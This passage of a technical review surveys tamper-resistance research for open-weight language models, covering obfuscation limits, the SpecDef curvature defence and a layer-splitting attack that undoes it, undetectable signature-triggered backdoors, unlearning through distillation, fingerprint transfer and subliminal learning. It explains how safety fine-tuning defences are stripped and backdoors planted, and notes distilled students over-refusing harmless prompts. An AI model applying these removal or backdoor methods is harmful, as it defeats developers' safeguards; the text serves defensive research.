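Cryptographers had already studied a similar question about ordinary software. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A software company might hope to mark each customer's copy and then obfuscate it so that the customer can't find the mark. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) proved that any obfuscator will, for some programs, reveal more than the program's behaviour.

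They also considered a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that have equal length and behave identically. If such obfuscation is possible, it rules out any watermark that leaves a program's behaviour exactly unchanged. Let P be the original program, P′ the marked one and O the obfuscator. An attacker who has P′ computes O(P′). Since P and P′ behave identically, the detector can't distinguish O(P′) from O(P), so it must either miss the mark in O(P′) or wrongly report one in O(P).

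The argument fails if the mark changes what the program does, even slightly. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) uses this to build watermarks that no efficient method can remove, under cryptographic assumptions. The marked programs compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and give wrong answers for a tiny share of inputs. An attacker can't correct those answers without knowing the right ones. *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (Liu and Zhandry, 2024) notes that provably secure watermarks for programs still seem limited to cryptographic tasks such as computing these functions, signing messages and decrypting them.

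The obfuscation argument doesn't rule out a text watermark, because a text watermark changes the probabilities of tokens. It is more relevant to marks that sit in the weights and are supposed to leave the text unchanged. For example, simply reordering the units inside a layer doesn't change a model's behaviour, but it could hide the LineageMark signature from its owner.

Christ and colleagues' watermark and the cryptographic ones are both secure because the attacker doesn't know what the unmarked version would have done. The attacker can't find this out for a pseudorandom function without the key, but can learn a great deal about an unmarked language model from ordinary text, which the developer trained it to imitate.

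## A proof that slowed fine-tuning can be sped up again

Christ and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, an attacker can't remove their watermark. In their 2026 paper comparing unlearning methods, Rosati and colleagues developed SpecDef, a defence that leaves a model's outputs unchanged but makes ordinary fine-tuning ruin the model. But they also proved that an attacker can undo any defence of this type by making the model larger, and that undoing a far stronger version requires making it only modestly larger still.

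### Why high curvature slows training

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its error is ½aw². The slope of the error is aw, so a training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

The number a is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. If η is 1/a, one step reaches the lowest point, at w = 0. If η is more than 2/a, each step overshoots so far that the error grows, and training diverges.

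A real model has billions of weights, which usually share one learning rate, η. Suppose the curvature is 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another. η has to stay below 0.0002, or training will diverge in the first direction. At η = 0.0001, each step covers only 0.01% of the remaining distance in the second direction, so cutting that distance to a hundredth takes about 46,000 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, one step at η = 1 would be enough.

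The Hessian is the matrix of all the second derivatives of the error, and its largest singular value is the strongest curvature in any direction. The standard formulas use a constant L that is at least this large. For a bowl-shaped error, Nesterov's method, which has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only slopes, comes within ε of the lowest error after

k = √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

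steps, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* is the lowest point. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies this number by about 100. For plain gradient descent on an error of any smooth shape, the corresponding number grows with L².

These formulas give an upper bound on the number of steps needed, and a particular model may need far fewer. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) based a defence on the ratio between the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values and gave a theory of it for linear models. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* shows that a high ratio does not guarantee slow training, because the error can still fall quickly if its slope at the released weights is steep.

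A developer could also try to slow training by releasing weights far from θ*, or by trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum. Rosati and colleagues consider both unpromising. A pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. Poor minima are rare and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. The remaining option is to slow training through curvature.

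### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. Rosati and colleagues prove that, for common kinds of network, the Hessian's largest singular value is at least

σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of one of the model's weight matrices. A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network, and the two cosines measure how well the directions of the three matrices line up. A network with one weight per layer shows how W affects the curvature. If the output is w₃w₂w₁x, its second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x, so making w₂ 10,000 times larger makes this curvature 10,000 times larger.

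Inflating a weight matrix would normally wreck the model's outputs, so SpecDef inserts a second layer that cancels the effect. It first writes the matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and Σ holds the singular values. It then multiplies the largest few singular values by a number α, which turns Σ into Σ′, and replaces W with two layers:

W = (U Σ Σ′⁻¹ Uᵀ) (U Σ′ Vᵀ)

The right-hand bracket is the inflated layer, and the left-hand one cancels the inflation, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors. SpecDef needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

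Suppose a layer consists of a single weight of 3, and α is 10,000. SpecDef replaces the 3 with two weights, 30,000 and 0.0001. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one step of AdamW moves a weight by roughly 0.00001. That would have changed the original 3 by 0.0003%, but it changes the 0.0001, and therefore the layer's output, by 10%. A few such steps in several layers are enough to ruin the model. The attacker could use a much lower learning rate, but many language models learn almost nothing at rates below 10⁻⁶.

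### Tests on language and image models

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge with ELM. They then fine-tuned the model on WMDP-Bio questions at five learning rates, with three seeds each. They counted an attack as a failure if the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Without SpecDef, the WMDP-Bio score passed 60% after an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every attack failed this way, typically within 10 to 20 steps.

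Protecting refusals required a larger multiplier. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on harmful questions and answers, α = 10,000 ruined only some of the runs at most learning rates, while α = 1,000,000 ruined all of them. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because inflated weights increase the effect of each AdamW step. Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only at strengths that make training diverge.

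SpecDef was also tested on an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, after another method had removed its ability to produce nudity. LoRA fine-tuning on 50 images restored the ability, and a detector counted an average of 311 instances of nudity in the test images. IMMA, an earlier defence for image models, reduced the count to 128, and SpecDef reduced it to zero. But when the attacker tried to restore a deleted Van Gogh style in a similar test with the same multiplier, the model ended up producing only black images. The zero may therefore mean that the attack broke the model, which still counts as a success for the defence. At a hundredth of the learning rate, the Van Gogh style came back about as fully as in an undefended model, and stopping it took a larger multiplier.

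Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had suggested Newton's method, which adjusts for curvature during training, as an attack on defences of this general kind. Rosati and colleagues tried three approximate versions against SpecDef on the Llama model. The most effective, Muon, sometimes worked at α = 10,000, but every run failed at 100,000. They also tried six training methods, including Newton's method itself, on a tiny network that sorted points into two classes. The best accuracy was 84% before SpecDef and 65% after it, while Newton's method scored only about 62% in both cases. SpecDef makes the curvature vary so sharply that an estimate of it goes out of date after a very small step.

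SpecDef does almost no harm until someone trains the model. Even with α at one billion, scores on four standard tests changed by at most one percentage point. But the defence blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful, so it fails the trainability condition that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had proposed. Quantization also broke the model immediately. A company that wanted to adapt the model to its customers' emails, or shrink it to fit on a laptop, would have to remove the defence first. SpecDef can keep users from accidentally losing refusals, but only by preventing them from customising the model.

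### Splitting each layer into several

Anyone who recognises SpecDef's paired layers can multiply each pair together to recover the original matrix, without any training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this but did not try to disguise the pairs, because their theorem also applies to better-hidden versions.

Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a model with n such matrices. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce it to

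M^(1/k)

by inserting at most (k − 1)n extra layers, without changing the model's outputs. For example, an attacker can write a matrix with largest singular value σ as a product of two matrices, whose largest singular values are r and σ/r. Making one smaller makes the other larger, so the best choice is to make them equal, at √σ. With k matrices, the best choice is σ^(1/k) for each.

If training works as long as no singular value exceeds some limit r, the attacker needs

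k ≥ log M / log r

The model's size therefore grows in proportion to k, which grows only with the logarithm of M. The developer has to square M to make the attacker double k.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on a single layer of the ELM-unlearned Llama model, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. They counted an attack as successful if the WMDP-Bio score reached 60%, which took 80 steps without SpecDef.

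| Multiplier α | Layers added | Root of α | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0 | 100,000 | Model ruined |
| 10⁵ | 1 | (10⁵)^(1/2) ≈ 316 | 62% after 130 steps |
| 10⁶ | 1 | (10⁶)^(1/2) = 1,000 | Model ruined |
| 10⁶ | 2 | (10⁶)^(1/3) = 100 | 60% after 100 steps |
| 10⁹ | 2 | (10⁹)^(1/3) = 1,000 | Model ruined |
| 10⁹ | 3 | (10⁹)^(1/4) ≈ 178 | 61% after 30 steps |

Every attack worked when the root was 316 or less and failed when it was 1,000 or more. If the limit is around 316, each added layer lets the attacker undo a multiplier about 316 times as large. Undoing a multiplier of a trillion would then take four added layers, since (10¹²)^(1/5) ≈ 251.

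Undoing SpecDef took more parameters when the developer had applied it to the whole model. The test used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning. SpecDef's extra layers had already increased its size from about 360 million parameters to 876 million. Removing the defence then took about 4 times as many parameters as the defended model had for a multiplier of 10⁵, 6 times for 10⁶ and 10 times for 10⁷. A single moderately inflated layer is harmless, but the effects multiply across many layers, so the attacker has to reduce each one further.

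Training an enlarged model with 4.99 billion parameters took 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7. If ten steps were still enough to remove the refusals, the attack would take 75 seconds. A much larger model might no longer fit on the attacker's computer, which would deter people with little money. These figures are only an upper limit on the time and memory an attacker needs, because for SpecDef as published, multiplying the paired layers together needs far less of both.

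### Which defences the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a developer can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. They assume that the inputs have a limited size and that the fixed parts of the network, such as its activation functions, do not amplify signals much. Most language models roughly satisfy both conditions. Together, the two theorems cover every defence that leaves the model's outputs unchanged and relies on very high curvature to stop training.

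The paper also claims that its attack applies to "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time for unsafe objectives". The theorems don't support such a broad claim, because training can be slow for reasons other than high curvature. The paper cites earlier studies to argue against relying on distance or poor minima, but it doesn't prove that these approaches must fail.

Their own measurements also point to a narrower conclusion. In the weights of models with earlier defences, including TAR, RMU and NPO, they found no singular value above about 15, much as in the original model. Splitting layers would achieve little in these models, since it only reduces inflated singular values. They accordingly say in an appendix that the framework does not rule out these defences as a class.

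Almost the opposite attack worked against those defences. Rosati and colleagues used a mild version of SpecDef to multiply singular values in 20 layers by 10. An RMU model that had not passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps then passed it after 23, and an NPO model passed it after 73. The undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, so the attack may partly have worked like a higher learning rate. The researchers suspect that the earlier defences create a flat region where harmful data produces very small gradients. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* recommends deliberately combining such flat regions with high curvature. The theorem would cover only the curvature part of that defence.

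| Defence | What holds the attacker back | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SpecDef and disguised versions of it | High curvature | Yes |
| TAR, RMU and NPO | Probably small slopes on harmful data | No |
| SEAM | Harmful training damages useful abilities | No |
| Data filtering | The facts are not in the weights | No |
| Keyed watermarks and fingerprints | The attacker lacks a secret | No |
| Hardware controls and encryption | The attacker can't freely use the weights | No |

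A defence that the theorem doesn't cover may still fail for other reasons, as TAR and RMU did. The attacker in the theorem needs no outside information, because the inflated singular values are visible in the weights, whereas Christ and colleagues' watermark depends on the attacker being uncertain about the original model. For real security, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets people compute only approved functions of encrypted data. Either would restrict what people can do with the weights, so the model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

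Splitting layers can't supply facts that a filtered model never learned, but missing facts don't guarantee slow training, according to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). Rewriting a model without changing its outputs leaves the information in it unchanged but can alter how fast it trains. The paper constructs a model that contains no information about the removed material, as measured by mutual information, yet recovers in a single training step. The attacker's data supplies the missing information, and the model is in a form that can learn it immediately. Meeting Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure, which also uses mutual information, therefore doesn't guarantee that undoing the erasure takes any minimum amount of training. The construction does not show that real filtered models are this easy to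 retrain.

One further test of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model does suggest that its resistance depended on the training settings. Rosati and colleagues trained it with larger batches at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and it passed 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 200 steps. At the same learning rate, 510 steps of six questions each had not been enough. They suspect that filtering had made the training signal noisy and that larger batches average out the noise. However, if each of the 200 steps used the full 160 questions, the model saw about ten times as many questions in total, which could also explain the result.

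### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

Four years earlier, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had shown how to build networks that gradient descent leaves unchanged. They were worried about a dishonest company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank that wants to assess loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor that approves any application with a particular secret alteration. Even if the bank couldn't find the backdoor, it might hope to destroy it by training the model a little further.

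Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if

∇ℓ(w) = 0

where w is the network's weights and ℓ is the error that the client tries to reduce. With a gradient of zero, gradient descent never moves the weights. The researchers prove that anyone can make any network persistent for every choice of ℓ. They put three copies of it side by side and add an output unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight in the copies can affect only one of them, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the voting unit's own weights don't alter the result either. Since the gradient lists the effect of changing each weight separately, every entry is zero.

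This guarantee holds for any training data and any number of steps, but only against someone who runs gradient descent on the network as delivered. Anyone who notices the three copies can delete two and keep a smaller network that does the same thing. The proof also relies on outputs being either 0 or 1, which lets the vote cancel a change completely. Language models output probabilities, and if the final unit averaged the three copies' probabilities, part of each change would reach the output. As with SpecDef, the protection depends on how the network is written down, which an attacker can change.

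The backdoor itself has a firmer basis. One version checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it is, the backdoor controls the output. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so in most natural designs the signature checker receives no gradient and training doesn't change it. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, even by studying the weights. But someone with the weights may be able to spot the signature checker and remove it.

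Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect, even with full access to the weights, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. These backdoors work in two simple types of network with one hidden layer. The researchers left open whether such a backdoor could also survive gradient descent.

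## What a student model inherits through distillation

Most of the attacks described so far change the released weights. Distillation instead trains a separate student on the model's outputs. A developer might distil a model to get a smaller one that costs less to run, and a thief might do it to remove a fingerprint. Distillation can also help with unlearning, where the developer doesn't want the student to inherit something the original model learned.

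### Two models with the same outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning would last if it looked perfect from the model's outputs. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the subject to forget. They pretrained a second model of the same design on only the English text, and they call it the oracle because it shows how a model behaves when it has never seen the Korean text.

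They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost exactly by the end of training.

Lee and colleagues then ran a relearning attack of 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean) at ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's speed. The same thing happened with a 300-million-parameter model meant to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

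A simple case shows how two models can behave identically and still relearn at different speeds. Suppose one part of a network makes a good guess, s, at the next Korean word, and a single weight, g, controls how much that guess affects the output:

output = rest of the network + g × s

Setting the gate g to zero gives the same output as a network without the Korean component s. But fine-tuning only has to change g to bring the Korean back in the first network, whereas the second has to learn s from scratch. Training the bilingual model to imitate the oracle rewards it for closing the gate but doesn't require it to remove s.

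Testing only a model's outputs therefore cannot show that unlearning will last. The same problem affects methods that distil into the original model. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses a teacher prompted to act as if it had never heard of, for example, Harry Potter. The student is the same model without the prompt, and it learns to match the teacher's highest-scoring tokens. The student resisted prompts designed to bring the knowledge back. But it started with the knowledge, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual student did, so its resistance to prompts is weak evidence that it would resist fine-tuning.

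### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who had an oracle could release it directly, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that takes little compute to make: the original model after ordinary unlearning. They unlearned with gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU, then trained a randomly initialised student to match the unlearned model on the original pretraining text.

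Entropy maximisation raised the teacher's average error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 per token. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have an error of log 256,000 ≈ 12.45. The unlearned teacher's predictions for Korean were almost uniform, so the student could learn very little Korean from them. The error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

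The distilled students relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the teacher unlearned with entropy maximisation. Distillation can't be expected to correct a teacher that still shows some of the unwanted skill and has lost much of the wanted one.

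The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires classifying every document. But the student trained for as many steps as the original model, so the method takes about as much compute as pretraining again.

### How UNDO trades compute for resistance

UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper version that starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

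1. *Unlearn.* The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which gives the weights θ_unlearned.
2. *Damage.* The developer makes a copy, shrinks all its weights and adds noise.
3. *Distil.* The damaged copy learns to match the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The second step uses the formula

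θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α and β both equal to 1 it is a new random network. Lee and colleagues mostly set β to 0.1, so the damage consists largely of shrinking. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Shrinking with no noise at all could also work.

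To measure the benefit, they compared performance on the forget set after an attack, P, for three models:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

The robustness score is 0 if UNDO is no better than unlearning alone and 1 if it is as good as perfect filtering. More damage made the models more robust but took longer to repair. With α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. RepNoise and another method designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect in the same tests.

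That compute is in addition to the original pretraining. A developer who plans ahead and can label the data would use less compute by filtering the data and training once. UNDO makes more sense for someone who already has a finished model, or who was going to distil it anyway.

The results were weaker on a real model and a realistic subject. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP tests for biology and cybersecurity. They distilled on 300 million tokens, only 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used for pretraining, and this was too little to repair heavy damage:

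| α (with β = 0) | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%, so the researchers had to use α = 0.25. The UNDO models resisted relearning better than models with unlearning alone, but scored 4.88 percentage points lower on MMLU on average. Other methods offered about the same balance between resistance and general ability.

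Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, and expect large developers to do better. If Gemma needed 35% of its pretraining data at α = 0.6, as the small language model did, it would need 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. Korean was also unusually easy to separate, because it made up half of the training text and shares little vocabulary with English, whereas hazardous biology is a small part of a much larger science. For now, the strong result therefore applies only to models with at most 300 million parameters and to attacks of 500 steps.

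### Marks that a copied model carries with it

Someone who steals a model by distilling it doesn't want the student to inherit the teacher's watermark or fingerprint. Text watermarks are hard to avoid because nearly everything the teacher writes carries the mark. Gu and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that a student trained on watermarked text also learns to favour the "green" tokens, which are the ones the watermark makes more likely.

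Fingerprints with a secret trigger usually don't pass to a student model. A thief who distills the model never sends the trigger, so the secret answer never appears in the student's training data. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Shape of Ownership* by training a student on 1,000 answers from fingerprinted versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Four schemes failed to identify the student: Instructional Fingerprinting, Scalable Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and one triggered by contradictions between turns of a conversation.

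A version of Gloaguen and colleagues' domain watermark, planted in mathematics instead of French, also failed to transfer to the student, even when 80% of the answers were mathematical. This failure is more surprising because the mathematical answers carried the watermark. The small dataset may explain it. At 300 tokens each, 1,000 answers would contain 300,000 tokens, while Gu and colleagues trained a green list into Llama 2 with 164 million tokens and the teacher's full probabilities.

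Sun and colleagues' own fingerprint, PROSE, is easier to learn from few examples. The owner chooses a subject and trains the model to end its answers on that subject with sentences that follow certain secret patterns of meaning. For example, a pattern in mathematics might connect a calculation with its numerical result in a particular way, whatever words the model uses. To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions and has another language model judge how many of the conclusions fit a pattern. Unmarked models match by chance at most 2.95% of the time, according to the team's estimate. To keep false accusations below one in a thousand, they require more matches than

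100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

which they round up to 22.

When 50 of the 1,000 training answers were about school mathematics, the student matched a pattern in 57 of 100 test answers. Larger shares of mathematics raised this to about 90. With no mathematics in the training data, the test failed. PROSE detects a thief who copies even part of the marked ability, but would miss one who copies only the model's translation skill. A thief who worked out the patterns could also avoid detection by rewriting the last sentence of each answer before training. Sun and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

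Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* that a model can inherit a fingerprint that nobody planted. The owner searches for a string of text that, when added to a multiple-choice question, makes the protected model switch to an answer it would otherwise almost never give. Models derived from the protected model should switch to the same answer more often than unrelated models do. The owner counts the switches across 20 such questions.

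In one distillation test, a Llama-2-7B student learned from 2,472 answers that Mistral-7B had given to ordinary multiple-choice questions, none of which contained the added strings. The student's agreement with Mistral rose from 49% to 68%. The fingerprint's AUC, the chance that the test ranks the student above an unrelated model, rose from 0.31 to 0.88. Three earlier methods of the same kind scored 0.50 or less on the trained student.

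This result comes from one student trained on one teacher. The paper lists eight unrelated models for Mistral, and a student that outscored seven of them would get an AUC of 0.88. An owner would want stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Part of the rise may also have come from the student learning to answer with a single letter, since the test counts any unclear reply as a miss. Training a second student on a different teacher's answers would have shown how much of the signal came from Mistral.

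### Whether refusals pass on

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found that developers can't rely on distillation to pass on a teacher's refusals along with its abilities when the training questions are all harmless. The students were small chat models that already refused harmful requests, and each teacher was a larger model from the same family that also refused them. The students trained on Dolly, a harmless dataset, and half of the loss measured the distance between their probabilities and the teacher's.

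For each student, the table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where that student changed most. The chat format includes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and the plain format leaves them out.

| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
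| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

In the chat format, a teacher that refused harmful requests gave the students little or no protection. Distillation damaged two of the students about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and it damaged Llama more. The plain format did less harm, but it also improved the students' ordinary answers less.

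Budathoki and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the format the student trains in, but their results suggest that the teacher's format matters too. On SORRY-Bench, harmful requests to the Gemma student succeeded 51.4% of the time when both models had used the chat format, 18.3% when only the student had, and 16.9% when only the teacher had.

Distillation can also make students refuse harmless prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that students distilled from a reasoning model refused 32% of harmless prompts about moral questions, while ordinary instruction-tuned models refused 0.52%. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students became less safe after distillation meant to improve their safety, although jailbreaks worked on their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1%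 of the time.

More targeted methods do better. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless instructions. The student learned safer behaviour from it without learning to refuse harmless requests. But this teacher supplied the refusals directly.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) came closest to testing whether safe behaviour can pass through data that contain no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one towards accepting harm to people and the other towards avoiding it. They then had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions and kept only the correct answers. They trained smaller students with different base models on these answers and tested them on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent chooses between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people.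 The figures are the share of cases in which the student avoided the harm.

| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points | 9.5 points |

Divergence tokens are the places in an answer where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. They made up about 2% of the text, and most were ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss narrowed the gap, while leaving out the same number of other tokens did not. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect. A later round of safety training made the students more careful but left a difference between them. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had a weaker and less consistent influence.

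Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between the students on tests of refusal, but the teachers hardly differed either. On SORRY-Bench, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 30.7% of requests and the harm-avoiding one with 31.4%. The result therefore does not show whether students inherit refusal. A direct test would take students that had never learned to refuse and train some on harmless answers from a teacher that refuses, and others on harmless answers from one that does not.

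### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards replies that contain anything but numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining replies, without the prompt, sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

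Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, it states that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let a small amount of training move the teacher to θ₀ + δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

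s = η JᵀJ δ

The product of the two changes is

s · δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the teacher acquired its love of cats through a small training step, δ points in a direction that makes answers about cats more likely. The student's step then makes them more likely too, or at worst has no effect.

The argument requires both models to start from the same weights. If they didn't, most of the difference between their outputs would be unrelated to δ, and the student's step might be too. The result also covers only small changes and doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, that both models need the same internal structures for linking a preference to a slight shift in the numbers.

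Tang and colleagues used small Pythia-160M models to test how much a teacher and student must share for the student to inherit a preference. They varied the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data, then trained many students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal. The middle column shows how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise among those students.

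| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is far weaker. Some of the strongest transfers between different models also took so much training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, and 1.2% of the time afterward.

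Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities inherit more. In this setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from different families. But the probabilities can directly reveal the teacher's preference for an animal, because the teacher makes that animal's name slightly more likely even in unrelated text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a related test, most of the transfer disappeared.

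Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished with full fine-tuning and depended on the prompt and the size of the LoRA adapter. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so not every model needs LoRA for the effect to occur.

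Students may also inherit more serious properties than a favourite animal this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors and simple capabilities passed to students subliminally. If a thief starts the student from the same public base model as the teacher, the student might therefore inherit a fingerprint even if the thief never sends its trigger, although Sun and colleagues' results suggest that owners can't count on this. Developers who distil an unlearned model have a reason to prefer a random start, which removes both the old knowledge in the student's weights and the starting point it shares with the teacher. UNDO's damaged copy keeps some of the old knowledge and some of the shared starting point.

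The table separates distillation by a developer, who chooses the teacher, the student and the data, from distillation by an outsider who wants the teacher's abilities without its watermark.

| Who distils | Property of the teacher | Does it pass to the student? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knowledge hidden by unlearning | Mostly not | The student starts from random or badly damaged weights and trains on enough text |
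| Developer | Knowledge hidden by unlearning | It stays in the student | The student starts as the original model |
| Developer | Refusals | Not reliably | Harmless data can weaken refusals that the student already has; SafeSteer's teacher supplied refusals directly |
| Developer | Readiness to accept or avoid harm | Often | Shown across model families with Qwen3-32B teachers; weaker with Mistral teachers |
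| Outsider | Text watermark | Yes | The student trains on enough watermarked text |
| Outsider | Fingerprint with a secret trigger | Usually not | The outsider never sends the trigger |
| Outsider | PROSE fingerprint | Yes | At least 5% of 1,000 training answers were on the marked subject; it failed at 0% |
| Outsider | Wu and colleagues' unplanted fingerprint | In the one case tested | Mistral-7B to Llama-2-7B, with 2,472 answers |
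| Either | Preference unrelated to the data | Sometimes | Strongest when both start from the same model; weak or absent through numbers between different models |

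## Which lessons carry from one property to another

The table compares eight properties that developers have tried to build into open weights.

| Property | What the weights store | Can the remover check success? | Data that removal needs | Reported removal cost | Effect of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
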